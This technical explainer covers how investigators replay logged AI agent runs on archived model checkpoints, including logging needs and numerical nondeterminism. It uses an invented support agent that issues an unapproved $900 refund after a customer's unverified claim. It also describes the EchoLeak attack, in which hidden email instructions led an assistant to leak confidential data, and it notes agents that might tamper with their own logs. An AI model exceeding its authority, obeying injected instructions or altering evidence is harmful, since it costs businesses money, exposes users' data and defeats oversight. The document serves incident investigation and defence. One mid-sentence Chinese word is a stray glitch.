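# Replaying Logged Interactions on Archived Model Checkpoints to Investigate AI Incidents

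## What it means to replay an AI incident

To replay an AI incident, investigators load a saved copy of the exact model that was running when the harm occurred, feed it the inputs preserved in the log, and study how it arrived at the harmful output. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) defines an incident as an event in which the use of an AI agent directly or indirectly causes harm, for example when an agent makes an unauthorised purchase. The method comes from software debugging, where programmers have long recorded faulty runs of a program so they can run them again. It also works for language models because of how they produce text.

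### How a language model produces text

A language model is a program that uses a very large set of learned numbers, called weights. The weights and the model's code together determine how it responds to an input. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved at one point in time. The model processes text as tokens, which are often words or parts of words, from a fixed vocabulary of tens or hundreds of thousands. In one pass, the model takes the tokens so far, called the context, and scores every token in the vocabulary as a candidate for the next position. These scores are called logits.

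*The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026), a tutorial on why AI agents behave differently from run to run, works through an example small enough to calculate by hand. The context is three tokens, "refund order please", and the vocabulary has four: `lookup_order`, `escalate_case`, `ask_clarify` and `deny_request`. The model's layers condense the context into a short list of numbers, here (1.0, 0.5). The weights include a list of the same length for each candidate token, along with a learned constant. To get a token's logit, the model multiplies the two lists number by number, sums the products and adds the constant. For `lookup_order`, the list is (2.0, 1.0) and the constant is zero, so the logit is 2.0 × 1.0 + 1.0 × 0.5 = 2.5. The other three logits are 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. Real models do the same with far longer lists and many layers. The intermediate numbers they compute at each layer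 for each token are called activations.

Logits can be negative and do not add up to anything in particular. The softmax function converts them into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here zᵢ is the logit of token i, the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and T is the temperature, a positive number that whoever runs the model can set. The exponential makes every value positive, and dividing by the sum makes the values add up to one. For the four logits above, the temperature has this effect:

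| Token | Logit | Probability at T = 0.5 | Probability at T = 1.0 | Probability at T = 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `lookup_order` | 2.5 | 0.869 | 0.637 | 0.453 |
| `escalate_case` | 1.35 | 0.087 | 0.202 | 0.255 |
| `ask_clarify` | 1.0 | 0.043 | 0.142 | 0.214 |
| `deny_request` | −1.0 | 0.001 | 0.019 | 0.079 |

A routine called the decoder then picks one token. One simple way is to lay the probabilities end to end along the interval from 0 to 1, draw a random number, and take the token whose stretch contains it. At temperature 1.0, `lookup_order` covers 0 to 0.637 and `escalate_case` covers 0.637 to 0.839. The model therefore looks up the order if the number drawn is 0.5 and escalates the case to a person if it is 0.7. The random numbers come from an algorithm that always produces the same sequence from the same starting value, called the seed.

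Many systems also cut off unlikely tokens before the draw. Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens. Top-p sampling keeps the smallest group of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. The sampling settings are the temperature, the cut-offs and the seed. The formula is undefined at a temperature of zero, so software that offers that setting usually skips the draw and takes the highest-scoring token.

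The chosen token is added to the end of the context, the model computes new logits for the longer context, and the cycle repeats until the output is complete. One different token early on therefore changes the input to every later step.

### From text to actions

An agent differs from a chatbot in that the model's text can trigger actions, through code around the model called the scaffolding. The scaffolding assembles the prompt from the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), the user's request and any other material. It then scans the model's output for a tool call, which is text in an agreed format that names a tool and its arguments, such as a database query or a payment. If it finds one, it runs the tool, appends the result to the context and runs the model again. A difference of a few tokens in the output can therefore lead to a different action, which returns a different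 result and changes the rest of the run.

Many models also write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they answer or act. They generate it token by token, like their other output, so a log can record it too. It often helps investigators because it may explicitly state a false assumption or an undesirable plan, but Ezell and colleagues caution that it does not always match the process that led to the action. The transcript is the ordered record of everything the model received and produced in one run. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) treats this record as the counterpart of the execution trace that programmers inspect when ordinary software fails.

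Take an invented example. An online camera shop runs a customer-support agent with three tools: one looks up orders, one issues refunds and one passes a case to a member of staff. The shop's rule is that any refund above $100 needs a staff member's approval. One afternoon the agent reads an email, looks up an order and refunds $900 that nobody approved. The log holds these entries, in order:

1. Run settings: the checkpoint's identifier, the version of the scaffolding, the temperature, the cut-offs, the seed and the time.
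2. System prompt: the shop's instructions, with the $100 rule and a description of the three tools.
3. Incoming email: a customer writes that a $900 camera arrived broken, wants the money back, and adds that a manager has already agreed to this by phone.
4. Model output: a short chain of thought to the effect that the order details are needed, then a call to the lookup tool.
5. Tool result: the order exists, the customer paid $900, the parcel arrived, and the approval field is blank.
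6. Model output: a chain of thought that mentions the manager's agreement, then a call to the refund tool for $900.
7. Tool result: the payment system confirms the refund.
8. Model output: a polite email telling the customer that the money is on its way.

Several explanations fit this log. The customer's claim about the manager may have swayed the model toward the refund. The blank approval field may have contributed, since a blank can mean "no approval" or "not filled in". The refund and escalation calls may have been almost equally probable, with the random draw selecting the refund. The scaffolding also let a $900 payment through without checking the amount against the limit, which an engineer can confirm by reading the code. Someone has to run the model again to tell the other explanations apart.

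### The record-and-replay principle

Programmers find many bugs by running a faulty program repeatedly on the same input and looking more closely each time, which only works if the fault recurs. *Execution replay and debugging*, a survey by Ronsse, De Bosschere and Chassin de Kergommeaux (2000), starts with the simple case of a program that does one thing at a time. Its code and input determine what it does, where "input" includes everything that reaches the program from outside, even the time of day it gets from the operating system. If a recorder logs all of this input during the first run and feeds it back later, the program behaves the same way again. When several processes run at once, the recorder must also capture either the order in which they interact or the values they pass to one another.

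In *Engineering Record And Replay For Deployability*, O'Callahan, Jones and colleagues (2017) describe the general method behind their debugging tool rr. They draw a boundary around some state and computation, record every input that crosses it and every source of unpredictability inside it, then run the computation again with the recorded values. If the recording missed nothing, the state inside the boundary during the replay matches the original. They name "black box" analysis of failures in deployed systems as one use.

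A replay does not repeat events outside the boundary. When rr replays a program that read a file, it supplies the data the program originally received instead of opening the file again. In the camera shop's case, a replay can also give the model the logged payment confirmation without another $900 leaving the account.

Where to draw the boundary depends on what the investigator wants to know. Ronsse and colleagues point out that a replay faithfully reproduces events above the level of the recording but gives no information about events below it. For an agent, one natural boundary is around the scaffolding. Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Repair or Resample?*, built such a system for groups of cooperating agents. It logs every request to a model or a tool together with the response. During a replay, it restarts the agents' software and compares each new request with the recorded one. If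 they match, it returns the recorded response; otherwise, it halts. No model runs until the investigator intervenes, because the responses come from the log.

Such a replay can show exactly how the shop's scaffolding turned a string of text into a payment, but not why the model produced that string. Investigating that requires drawing the replay's boundary around the model and computing the model's answers again.

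### The model as a fixed function

Seen from that boundary, one call to a model has the form

output = f(weights, input tokens, sampling settings, random numbers, arithmetic details)

where f stands for the model's code and the decoder. Hydari and Iqbal make the same point in their own notation: before anyone fixes the random numbers, the output is a draw from a probability distribution, and once everything on the right-hand side is fixed, the output is fully determined. Arithmetic details are the precision of the numbers, the hardware and the low-level routines, which matter because computers round their results and the rounding can vary with how a server happens to process a request.

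A complete record suffices for an exact replay, which can be shown one token at a time. Suppose two copies of the model have the same weights, context, sampling settings and arithmetic, and their random-number generators are in the same state. They compute the same probabilities and draw the same random number, so they pick the same token. Both copies append that token to their contexts, and their generators advance by the same step, so the same conditions hold for the next token, and so on to the end of the output. If a condition fails at any token, the two copies can pick different tokens there, and their outputs may never match again.

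Ronsse and colleagues assume in their survey that a program's code does not change while it runs. The equivalent assumption for a language model is that its weights, which are set in training, do not change while it is in use. This is true of the usual kind of deployed model. When an agent appears to remember an earlier conversation, the scaffolding has normally put notes from it into the context. These notes are input tokens, so they belong in the log.

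The archived checkpoint preserves the function that issued the refund, so investigators can examine it directly. They can run it a thousand times without altering it, whereas a human witness remembers the previous interview. An updated model sold under the same product name has different weights and is therefore a different function, so its behaviour is at best indirect evidence about the one that acted. Ezell and colleagues accordingly list the exact model version among the information needed to reconstruct an incident, along with the complete inputs and runtime details such as the temperature and the seed.

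### Three kinds of replay

With the checkpoint and the log in hand, an investigator can do three different things, and each answers a different question.

Forced replay shows what the model computed. The investigator feeds the logged tokens, including the model's own output, back through the archived model as one sequence, without letting it pick new ones. At every position, the model computes the logits and activations for the text up to that point. Engineers also call this teacher forcing, a term from neural network training, or prefilling. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) use the technique in *DiFR* to check whether a provider ran a model correctly. They note that it often processes tokens three to five times as fast as ordinary generation, because the whole text is already there and the machine can work on many positions in parallel.

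In the refund case, the關鍵 position is where the tool's name begins. If forced replay gives the refund tool a probability of 0.55 there and the escalation tool 0.43, random sampling played a large part in the choice, at least at that token. If it gives the refund tool 0.99, sampling played almost no part. However, the chain of thought just before that token may already have settled on a refund, so a high probability there does not mean that a refund was likely when the email came in. Forced replay also works on any text, including text the model never wrote, so a replay that runs without error does not show that the transcript is genuine.

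An exact re-run tests whether the event can be reproduced. The archived model receives the logged inputs, settings and seed and generates again, under conditions meant to reproduce the logged output token for token. Tool results come from the log as long as the new run makes the same calls. If the model makes the same refund call, word for word, that is strong evidence that the log contains what determined the output and that the archived checkpoint is the right one. A failure is harder to interpret, because an input may be missing from the log, the checkpoint may be the wrong one, or a tiny rounding difference may have changed which of two almost equally likely tokens the model chose. Karvonen and colleagues say that bit-for-bit reproduction is rarely achievable in practice.

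Resampling measures how likely the event was. The investigator picks a point in the transcript, keeps everything before it, and has the model generate many continuations from there with new random numbers. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Thought Branches* that researchers cannot understand a reasoning model from one chain of thought, because it is a single draw from a distribution of possible ones. In one experiment, they took transcripts that ended in a harmful act and generated 100 continuations for each sentence of the reasoning to see how the share of harmful endings changed.

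Investigators have to estimate such a share from repeated runs because they cannot calculate it directly. Forced replay gives the probability of each single token, but too many different wordings can lead to a refund to add up all their probabilities. Hydari and Iqbal calculate that a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 9.5 × 10⁹³ sequences of just 20 tokens. If k of n runs end in a refund, the estimate is p = k/n, with a standard error of roughly √(p(1 − p)/n). Three refunds in 100 runs give an estimate of 3 per cent, with a standard error of about 1.7 percentage points. No refunds in 100 runs would still be compatible with a true rate of up to about 3 per cent.

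The starting point matters as much as the number of runs. *It's the Problem, Not the Path* (2026) describes cutting a chain of thought short and sampling continuations as the standard tool for finding out what a piece of reasoning contributed, but objects that such studies measure what a given beginning leads to without measuring what happens if the model starts over. Suppose 90 of 100 runs end in a refund when they start just after the sentence about the manager's agreement, and 88 of 100 do when they start from the email, before any reasoning. The sentence then added almost nothing, although the first figure alone would suggest that it caused the refunds.

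An exact re-run and a resampling can also give different results and both be right. The re-run may return the $900 refund every time, while resampling from the email produces it in only 2 runs out of 100, because the logged seed always leads to the refund and other seeds seldom do. The re-run shows that the shop's record of that afternoon is sound. The shop can use the 2 per cent rate to estimate what to expect if it leaves the agent running, which at a thousand such emails a month would be about twenty unauthorised refunds.

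## What has to be recorded and kept

A reader can follow what happened with the refund from the eight entries in the camera shop's log, but an engineer couldn't replay it from them. Entry 2, for example, holds the system prompt as the shop wrote it, while the model received a longer sequence of tokens that other software had assembled around that prompt. A replay requires a record of everything the model received and produced during the run, and everything an engineer needs to rebuild the same model and run it the same way.

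### What the model received and produced

The most important item to record is the full token sequence given to the model at each call. To build it, the scaffolding first assembles the prompt and may shorten it. Code called the chat template then joins the messages into one string, with special markers showing where each speaker's text begins and ends. Finally, the tokenizer turns that string into token numbers.

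Pan's *Agent Incident Forensics*, a practitioner's blog post, warns against logging only the prompt a developer wrote, because retrieval, trimming and hidden additions change it before it reaches the model. For example, a developer's blog post titled *what is reasoning* describes how DwarfStar, a program that runs language models, switches reasoning off by inserting the end-of-reasoning marker before the model has written any reasoning. If the shop's log lacked that one marker, a forced replay would feed the model a different sequence, and every later logit could change.

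The record should hold token IDs as well as text, since different token sequences can produce the same text. For example, the model may have generated "refund" as "ref" plus "und", while the tokenizer would encode the word as a single token.

Investigators also need to know where each piece of the sequence came from. Suppose the shop added the $100 rule to its system prompt a week after the refund, in response to it. Anyone who replayed the email with the new prompt would wrongly conclude that the model had broken a rule in its context. Tool definitions, the descriptions of each tool that the scaffolding puts into the context, carry a similar risk. If the refund tool's description read "use when a manager has agreed" that afternoon, the shop's wording may explain the refund, and a replay with a corrected description would hide this.

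The log should include the customer's raw email, with attachments and any text that a mail program does not display. An attacker can hide instructions in white text on a white background. If the shop kept only a screenshot, it would miss those instructions and look for the fault in the model.

Some agents also search a collection of documents and add the passages they find to the context. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) proposes a record format that identifies the passages that entered the context, rather than everything the agent could have searched. Without such a record, the shop could not tell whether its agent had found an old policy page with a $1,000 limit. An identifier is useful only while the passage it refers to stays the same. In *Beyond Predictable Paths*, a paper on reporting security incidents that involve agents, Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues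 (2026) therefore ask for a version number or, where none exists, a full copy.

They also want a full copy of any data the agent can change, such as its memory notes. A note from March saying that this customer's refunds are pre-approved could explain the $900 on its own, and the agent may have overwritten it since. TRACE, the agent-testing system in *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (2026), logs a memory each time the scaffolding selects it, puts it into words, inserts it into the context or later modifies it.

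A complete transcript can be misleading if the model received only a trimmed version. When a conversation grows too long, the scaffolding may cut the oldest messages or replace them with a summary. If it had cut the $100 rule, a replay of the full transcript would give the model a rule it didn't have during the incident, and the model might well pass the case to staff. Pan advises logging the conversation as the model received it, after any cutting and summarising.

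Tool results change too. If an employee fills in the blank approval field the next morning, a new lookup returns a different order from the one the model received. *AgentRewind* (2026) describes a system for rewinding agents to an earlier step. The system stores these exchanges compactly, writing one line per model call or tool call, with an identifier and a hash of the input. (A hash is a short string that a standard algorithm computes from some data. In practice, any change to the data changes the hash.) For a model call, the line also holds the messages, the settings, the tool definitions and the response. For a tool call, it holds the tool's name, the arguments, the returned value and any error.

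The model's reasoning comes just before the refund call in the token sequence, so a forced replay without that reasoning cannot recover the probability the model assigned to the call. Asking the model afterwards why it issued the refund does not replace the missing reasoning. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) distinguishes replay from having a model invent a rationale after the fact.

The log must include the model's output from before the scaffolding processed it. If the model had written 9.00 and the scaffolding had dropped the decimal point, the payment record would still show $900 and the shop would blame the model. The log must also include the decisions of filters, the programs that check inputs and outputs for forbidden content. A filter might have blocked the agent's first attempt to pass the case to staff because the message contained a phone number, which would make the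 refund the agent's second attempt to handle the case.

Timestamps show whether a manager's approval arrived before or after the payment. Pustozerova and colleagues caution that clocks on different machines can show different times, so it helps to give each event a running number as well.

### What it takes to rebuild the model

A perfect transcript is of little use for a replay if investigators run it through the wrong model. The following items specify which model was used and how it was run.

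| Item | What it is | What goes wrong in the refund case without it |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint hash | A hash of the file that holds the weights | Investigators may load a later version that passes such cases to staff, and find no fault |
| Tokenizer | The program and vocabulary that turn text into token numbers | The same email becomes different numbers, which may stand for other words in the archived model |
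| Chat template | The code that joins the messages and adds the markers | The boundary between the shop's rule and the customer's email may look different to the model |
| Adapters | Small sets of extra weights that adjust a model for one customer or task | If the shop had trained an adapter on old cases in which staff granted refunds, the base model would lack that tendency |
| Quantisation | The rounding of weights to fewer bits to save memory | Slightly different logits can reverse a close choice between a refund and a call to staff |
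| Inference code | The software that runs the model and picks tokens, with its version | Another version may apply the cut-offs differently and exclude a token that the original could pick |
| Hardware layout | The type and number of chips, and how they divide the work | Different chips may round differently, so an exact re-run can fail with everything else correct |
| Sampling settings | The temperature, the cut-offs and the seed | Without the seed, nobody can repeat the original draw; with the wrong temperature, the estimated refund rate is wrong |

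Forced replay and resampling don't need the original seed, but resampling does need the original temperature and cut-offs. An exact re-run needs every row of the table, and even that may not be enough. *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026) treats a seed as useful but no guarantee that a remote service or a local program will produce the same output again. It also recommends recording both the settings a developer requested and the settings the software sent, because a library may silently drop or replace a setting.

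### Matching records to causes

Which items matter most depends on the explanations that investigators want to test. Ezell and colleagues sort the causes of agent incidents into three groups:

- System factors are the same in every use of the agent. They include the training data and feedback, the training methods, the system prompt and the scaffolding.
- Contextual factors belong to the particular case, such as an unclear task, a faulty tool or a malicious email.
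- Cognitive errors are visible flaws in how the agent observes, understands, decides or acts. They stand closest to the harm and arise from the other factors.

Ezell and colleagues stress that they use "cognitive" to describe behaviour, without implying a human-like mind. In the refund case, overlooking the blank approval field would be an error of observation. Treating the customer's claim as an approval would be an error of understanding, and putting the customer's wish above the shop's rule would be an error of decision-making.

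To find out which causes apply, they call for activity logs, system documentation and access, and information about tools. The model's reasoning and actions can bear on all the causes, while tool information mainly helps with contextual ones. They single out two items as useful primarily for reconstructing an incident: the system's configuration and access to the model itself. They also separate what belongs in an incident report from what a company should hold until an investigator asks for it:

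| Information | In the incident report | Held for investigators |
|---|---|---|
| Activity logs | Redacted logs, or the parts that are not sensitive | Complete inputs and outputs of the model and every other component, with times and identifiers |
| System documentation and access | Links to public documents, the exact version, non-sensitive settings | Training and design documents and a change log for each version; in severe cases, the scaffolding code and access to the model |
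| Tool information | The tool's identity, version, functions, instructions and access requirements | Each action and result, errors, how the agent gained access, and the tool's state before, during and after |

The tool's state is easy to forget because it may not appear in the transcript. Ezell and colleagues note that a browser-operating agent's snapshots may not show whether someone accepted a data-collection policy in an earlier session. Similarly, the shop's refund tool might still have been logged in under a manager's account from the morning, in which case the payment system would not have required approval.

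Ezell and colleagues apply the framework to EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant with access to a user's emails and files. An attacker could send an email with hidden instructions that led the underlying model to reveal confidential data, without the user doing anything. Researchers reported the flaw and Microsoft fixed it. From public information, Ezell and colleagues could establish that the scaffolding caught neither the malicious input nor the harmful output, but not how it worked or what its limits were. They knew the attack came through the inbox, but little about which emails would trigger it.

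What went wrong inside the model also remained unclear. Copilot may have failed to distinguish the hidden commands from the user's requests, or it may have identified them as malicious and complied anyway. The right repair depends on which happened, since marking outside text more clearly might help in the first case but do little in the second. Ezell and colleagues want the email, the intermediate prompts, the outputs and the model's reasoning in order to determine the cause. They also ask for documentation of Copilot's defences and of the patch, so that investigators can judge whether the repair was adequate.

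### When someone may have attacked the agent

EchoLeak involved an attacker, and the framework of Ezell and colleagues only partly covers such cases. Pustozerova and colleagues consulted 23 experts from universities and industry on what a report should contain when someone has compromised an agent's security. They add three things to the earlier framework: what the agent read from and wrote to its memory, who delegated the task to whom, and how multiple agents were connected and what messages they exchanged. Suppose a separate agent had sorted the camera shop's mail and attached the note "approved" to the customer's email. A log of the refund agent alone would show the note but not where it came from, and the shop might spend weeks examining the wrong model.

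They also distinguish an agent's design from what happened in the run. A report should list the tools available to the agent and those it used, as well as how much autonomy it was meant to have and how much it exercised. The shop's agent was supposed to need a person's approval to pay out more than $100, but in effect it could pay out $900 without approval. However, their table of reporting elements has no entry for the model's exact version, sampling settings or seed. A report based only on that table would help to trace an attack but would not allow an exact re-run, although they name reproducing incidents as one possible purpose of reporting.

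An attacker, or a compromised agent with access to its own log, could also tamper with the evidence. *NovaFabric* (2026), a paper on a recorder for agents, holds that a log anyone can edit is not evidence. Pan describes a common protection, the hash chain, in which each entry's hash also covers the previous entry's hash. If someone changes entry 5 of the refund log, its hash no longer matches the one used in entry 6. The chain gives little protection against someone who can recompute all the hashes, so the shop would have to store the latest hash somewhere outside its control. The chain also cannot expose an entry that was false from the start. To detect such entries, *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* uses separate programs to record the agent's tool traffic, shell commands and file changes, then compares their records with the agent's own account.

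More detailed logs can attract attackers. Pustozerova and colleagues warn that someone might provoke an incident so that the report discloses trade secrets or personal data. They therefore separate the evidence a company logs from the part it discloses, and leave open which items should be mandatory. When a company withholds something, *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends marking it as withheld, so that investigators know it was captured and can ask for it.

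### Who holds which part

The camera shop probably uses a model that a provider runs on its own servers, and sends it requests through an API, an interface that lets one company's software call another's. Chan, Ezell and colleagues (2024) point out in *Visibility into AI Agents* that whoever operates an AI system can in principle access all its inputs and outputs, while the provider of a tool knows only what concerns its own service. So the payment company has the $900 request but not the email. The shop has the email, its own system prompt, the tool results and the visible output. The model's provider has the token sequence, the weights and the details of the servers.

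The largest gap in the shop's records is the model's reasoning. According to *Thinking*, a page of Anthropic's API documentation, as of November 2026 no setting returns the raw chain of thought of its Claude models. A customer can get a summary written by a different model, but many recent models return an empty field by default. The customer also receives the full reasoning in encrypted form, and the customer's software sends it back with the next request so that the model can continue from it. The shop should keep these encrypted strings because Anthropic's servers can decrypt them.

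OpenAI's guide to its reasoning models describes a similar arrangement, in which customers can see how many reasoning tokens the model used but not their text. Developers who run gpt-oss, a model whose weights OpenAI has published, can see its raw reasoning. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* explains how they should treat that reasoning and confirms that the hosted models do not offer it.

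The shop cannot be sure of the exact input either. Anthropic writes the reasoning settings into the prompt and decides for each model which earlier reasoning stays in the context. OpenAI's models before GPT-5.6 leave out reasoning from earlier turns by default, but the GPT-5.6 models include it. OpenAI's API reference also describes compaction, which condenses a long conversation into an item with encrypted content. If compaction had dropped the $100 rule, the shop could not tell from its own log.

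In API versions from 21 October 2026 onward, Anthropic rejects any request that sets the temperature, top-p or top-k, so the shop has no sampling settings of its own to record. For Claude models from version 4.6 onward, it also rejects requests that supply the beginning of the model's answer, so only Anthropic, or someone with its help, can cut the logged answer off in the middle and have the model continue from there.

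Other data exist only if the customer requests them. OpenAI lists web search sources, file search results, the output of code the model ran, and the log-probabilities of the output tokens (the logarithms of the probabilities the model gave them). If the shop had requested the log-probabilities, it might have known without a replay how close the choice between the refund and the call to staff was. OpenAI's *Input Items* describes a way to list a response's inputs afterwards, but this presumably works only while OpenAI still stores the response.

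The model's identity is uncertain too. *NovaFabric* notes that a service's weights can change without notice, and so can its routing, which determines the model or server that handles a request. TRACE therefore records both the model name in the request and the name the provider reports back. If the names differ, the shop knows that something changed, but different weights may have run even if the names match. Only the provider can supply the checkpoint's hash.

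Investigators therefore have to join the two companies' records, which requires an identifier that appears in both. Ezell and colleagues note that OpenAI's users can attach a conversation's identifier to a complaint, which lets the company find the matching logs. The shop should store the provider's identifier with every call and ask for the provider's logs early, since the provider may delete them after some weeks. Under some contracts, the provider may never keep them.

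### What to store and what to compute again

Activations are missing from the list of fields, even though investigators may want to examine them, because they take up far too much space. Suppose the refund agent's run had grown to 100,000 tokens. At 4 bytes per token number, the sequence takes up 400,000 bytes, or 0.4 megabytes. Now take a model with 80 layers that represents each token in each layer as a list of 8,192 numbers, at 2 bytes per number. One such list per token and layer comes to

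100,000 × 80 × 8,192 × 2 bytes ≈ 131 gigabytes,

more than 300,000 times the size of the token sequence. The true figure would be higher, because a layer computes several intermediate lists for each token.

The weights of a model with a trillion parameters, at 2 bytes each, take up 2 terabytes. That is as much as the activations of about 15 such runs, but a single copy of the weights serves every run of that checkpoint. Forced replay can recompute the activations from the stored tokens, with only small rounding differences. It therefore makes sense to keep the tokens and the weights, and to recompute the activations only for the runs that someone investigates.

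Logging only a sample of runs would save little space. At a thousand emails a month, each with a 100,000-token run, the camera shop's token sequences for the month would take up 0.4 gigabytes. Storing each call's full input separately would multiply the space needed, since later calls repeat most of the earlier text, but the log can store the repeated text once and refer to it by its hash. Pan also objects to sampling because the request that a company left out may be the one a customer disputes a month later.

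## Why the same prompt can give a different output

Suppose the camera shop gives its agent the customer's email again the next day, and this time the agent passes the case to staff. The random draw may have come out differently, the model's input may have changed without anyone noticing, or the computer may have rounded its numbers differently.

The random draw is the easiest of these to deal with, since reusing the original seed normally reproduces the same random numbers. At a temperature of zero there is no random draw, so many developers expect the same output every time.

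Hidden input changes, such as a new memory note or a different policy page, are harder to spot. Even the date could matter if the scaffolding inserts it and the shop's 30-day limit for returns has just passed. Hydari and Iqbal point out that in such cases the second model call isn't really a repeat of the first. They also list causes outside the model, such as a changed database row or a retry after a timeout, none of which a seed controls. An investigator can test for a changed input by comparing the logged token IDs of the two calls.

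If the model's raw output still differs even though the token IDs and weights match and the temperature is zero, the likely cause is the arithmetic.

### Why the order of addition matters

Computers usually store fractional numbers in floating-point form, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits and an exponent. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 post by Horace He, illustrates this with three digits. The exact sum of 1230 and 23.4 is 1253.4, but only 1250 fits. Ordinary 64-bit numbers keep about 16 digits, and they lose information in the same way:

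(0.1 + 1e20) − 1e20 = 0

0.1 + (1e20 − 1e20) = 0.1

Here 1e20 is a one followed by twenty zeros. In the first line, the 0.1 is too small to change any digit the computer stores for 1e20, so it is lost before the subtraction. In the second line, the large numbers cancel first, so the 0.1 remains. He also took eight numbers whose true total is zero, added them in 10,000 random orders, and got 102 different results.

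In a real language model, each logit is a sum of thousands of products. Models also tend to use coarser number formats than 64-bit. FP32, a 32-bit format, keeps 23 binary digits after the leading 1, FP16 keeps 10, and BF16, a common choice for running models, keeps 7. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1.0. The next BF16 number above 1 is about 1.0078. If the computer adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.0043, which is more than half the gap between 1 and 1.0078, so the total rounds up to 1.0078. If it starts with 1.0 and adds the small numbers one at a time, each addition rounds back down to 1. In FP32, both orders give the same result.

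### What changes the order

The older explanation is that outputs differ because of timing. Language models run on graphics processors (GPUs), which have many cores that work in parallel. If each core adds its partial result to a shared total as soon as it finishes (an operation called an atomic add), the order of the additions depends on the order in which the cores finish, so the same calculation could give a different result each time.

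He accepts that atomic adds have this effect but denies that they explain the behaviour of language models. In his test, a GPU multiplied the same two matrices a thousand times, and every result was identical to the last bit. The small programs that run these operations on a GPU, called kernels, rarely need atomic adds. There are usually enough separate sums for each core to compute a whole one, and when several cores must share a sum, programmers can fix the order in which the cores combine their parts. According to He, the calculation that produces a model's logits normally contains no atomic adds. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) lists them among the possible sources because some libraries use them for speed, so an investigator should check whether the software that was running used them.

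He's own explanation rests on how servers share their hardware:

1. A server processes requests from several users together, as a batch, because this makes better use of the GPU.
2. The number of requests in the batch changes the shape of the matrices, and the software selects a method of calculation to suit the shape. With a large batch, each core can work through complete sums. With a small one, some cores would stand idle, so the software may split each sum among several cores.
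3. Splitting a sum changes the order of addition. In the BF16 example, one core that starts with 1.0 ends at 1, but if a second core adds the two small numbers separately, the combined total is 1.0078. (Real kernels often round less frequently than this, which makes the differences smaller.)
4. The load on the server changes from moment to moment, so the same prompt lands in batches of different sizes.

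A server's answer to a prompt can depend on the other requests it processes at the same time. Given the same set of requests, the server would return the same answers, but a customer cannot see or control the other requests, so the answers appear to vary at random. Horace He demonstrated the effect by multiplying the first row of a matrix by another matrix, first on its own and then together with the other 2,047 rows. The two results for that row differed by up to 1,669. Each number in the results was a sum of 4,096 products, each of which could reach a million. Repeating the comparison reproduces the same difference.

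This explanation is more useful to investigators than the timing explanation, because a server can log the size of a batch, but nobody can recover the order in which thousands of cores finished in a past run. He also notes that in most matrix libraries a request's position within the batch makes no difference. The explanation has gained acceptance among developers of serving software. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025), which describes work on the serving program SGLang, adopts it, and *LLM-42* (2026) also attributes the variation to rounding combined with changing batches.

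Like batch size, caching can change the shape of the calculation. Servers cache intermediate results for earlier tokens to avoid recomputing them, and *Vosti* (2026) lists several ways a server may split, share or recompute this work. In his example, a kernel processes tokens in blocks of 32, so a sequence of 128 tokens fills four blocks. If 80 of the tokens come from the cache and the kernel handles the other 48 separately, the cached tokens take up three blocks and the rest take up two, so the kernel splits the sums differently. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) studies this kind of variation with every request sent alone, so even a batch size of one does not guarantee the same output.

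Forced replay can also produce slightly different logits from the original run, even on the same machine, because it computes many positions in one pass, whereas the original run generated its output one token at a time using the cache. Any check that compares the logits therefore has to tolerate some numerical noise.

### The test with 1,000 runs

Horace He generated 1,000 completions of the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" with Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct-2507, a large open-weight model, at temperature zero and 1,000 tokens per completion. There were 80 distinct completions, and the most common one appeared only 78 times.

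All 1,000 outputs were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to the point where the text begins to name Feynman's birthplace. At the 103rd token, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". There were 80 distinct outputs in all, so most of the variety must have come from later differences among the 992.

He then repeated the test with batch-invariant kernels, which add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, and all 1,000 completions were identical. This is strong evidence for his explanation, because he changed only the suspected cause and the variation vanished. But he tested only one prompt on one model, and the share of matching answers could be very different for others.

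### How a rounding difference becomes a different answer

At a temperature of zero, a tiny error in the tokens' scores can change which token the model picks only if the top two scores are nearly tied.

Yuan and colleagues show such a swap. In one run, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75 per cent and "have" 43.91 per cent. In another run of the same question, it gave "have" 46.65 per cent and "know" 46.64 per cent. The first pair corresponds to a logit gap of ln(0.4975/0.4391) ≈ 0.125, which is the distance between neighbouring BF16 numbers from 16 to 32. The two logits were therefore probably one rounding step apart in the first run and equal in the second.

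Once two runs produce different tokens, their contexts differ, and their later outputs can diverge further. The final result may still be the same, since two differently worded chains of thought can both lead to a refund. But if the tokens differ at the start of a tool's name, the runs can call different tools, and the camera shop may issue a refund in one run but not in the other.

In *MarginGate*, Chu, Zhou and Zhang (2026) measured how often such flips occur. They ran five open-weight models at various batch sizes and compared the outputs with those of a repeatable reference run. They counted only positions up to the first difference, because later differences are not due to rounding alone. Between 0.3 and 1.3 per cent of tokens flipped. For the four ordinary instruction-following models, the reference token was always among the batched run's top three candidates.

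Chu and colleagues tracked the cached intermediate results and found that the deviation stayed flat until the first flip, then jumped to between 12 and 82 times its earlier level in the models' last layers. Yuan and colleagues instead write that small errors accumulate as the model generates text, until the output changes. Chu and colleagues' results suggest that long answers diverge mainly because they pass more near-ties, and that the error at each near-tie is no larger late in an answer than early on.

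A short calculation shows why length matters. Suppose each token has a 0.001 chance of flipping, independently of the others. The chance that all 1,000 tokens match is then

0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37,

so almost two runs in three would differ somewhere. At the lowest rate that Chu and colleagues found, 0.3 per cent, only about 5 per cent of runs would match. At 1.3 per cent, about two in a million would.

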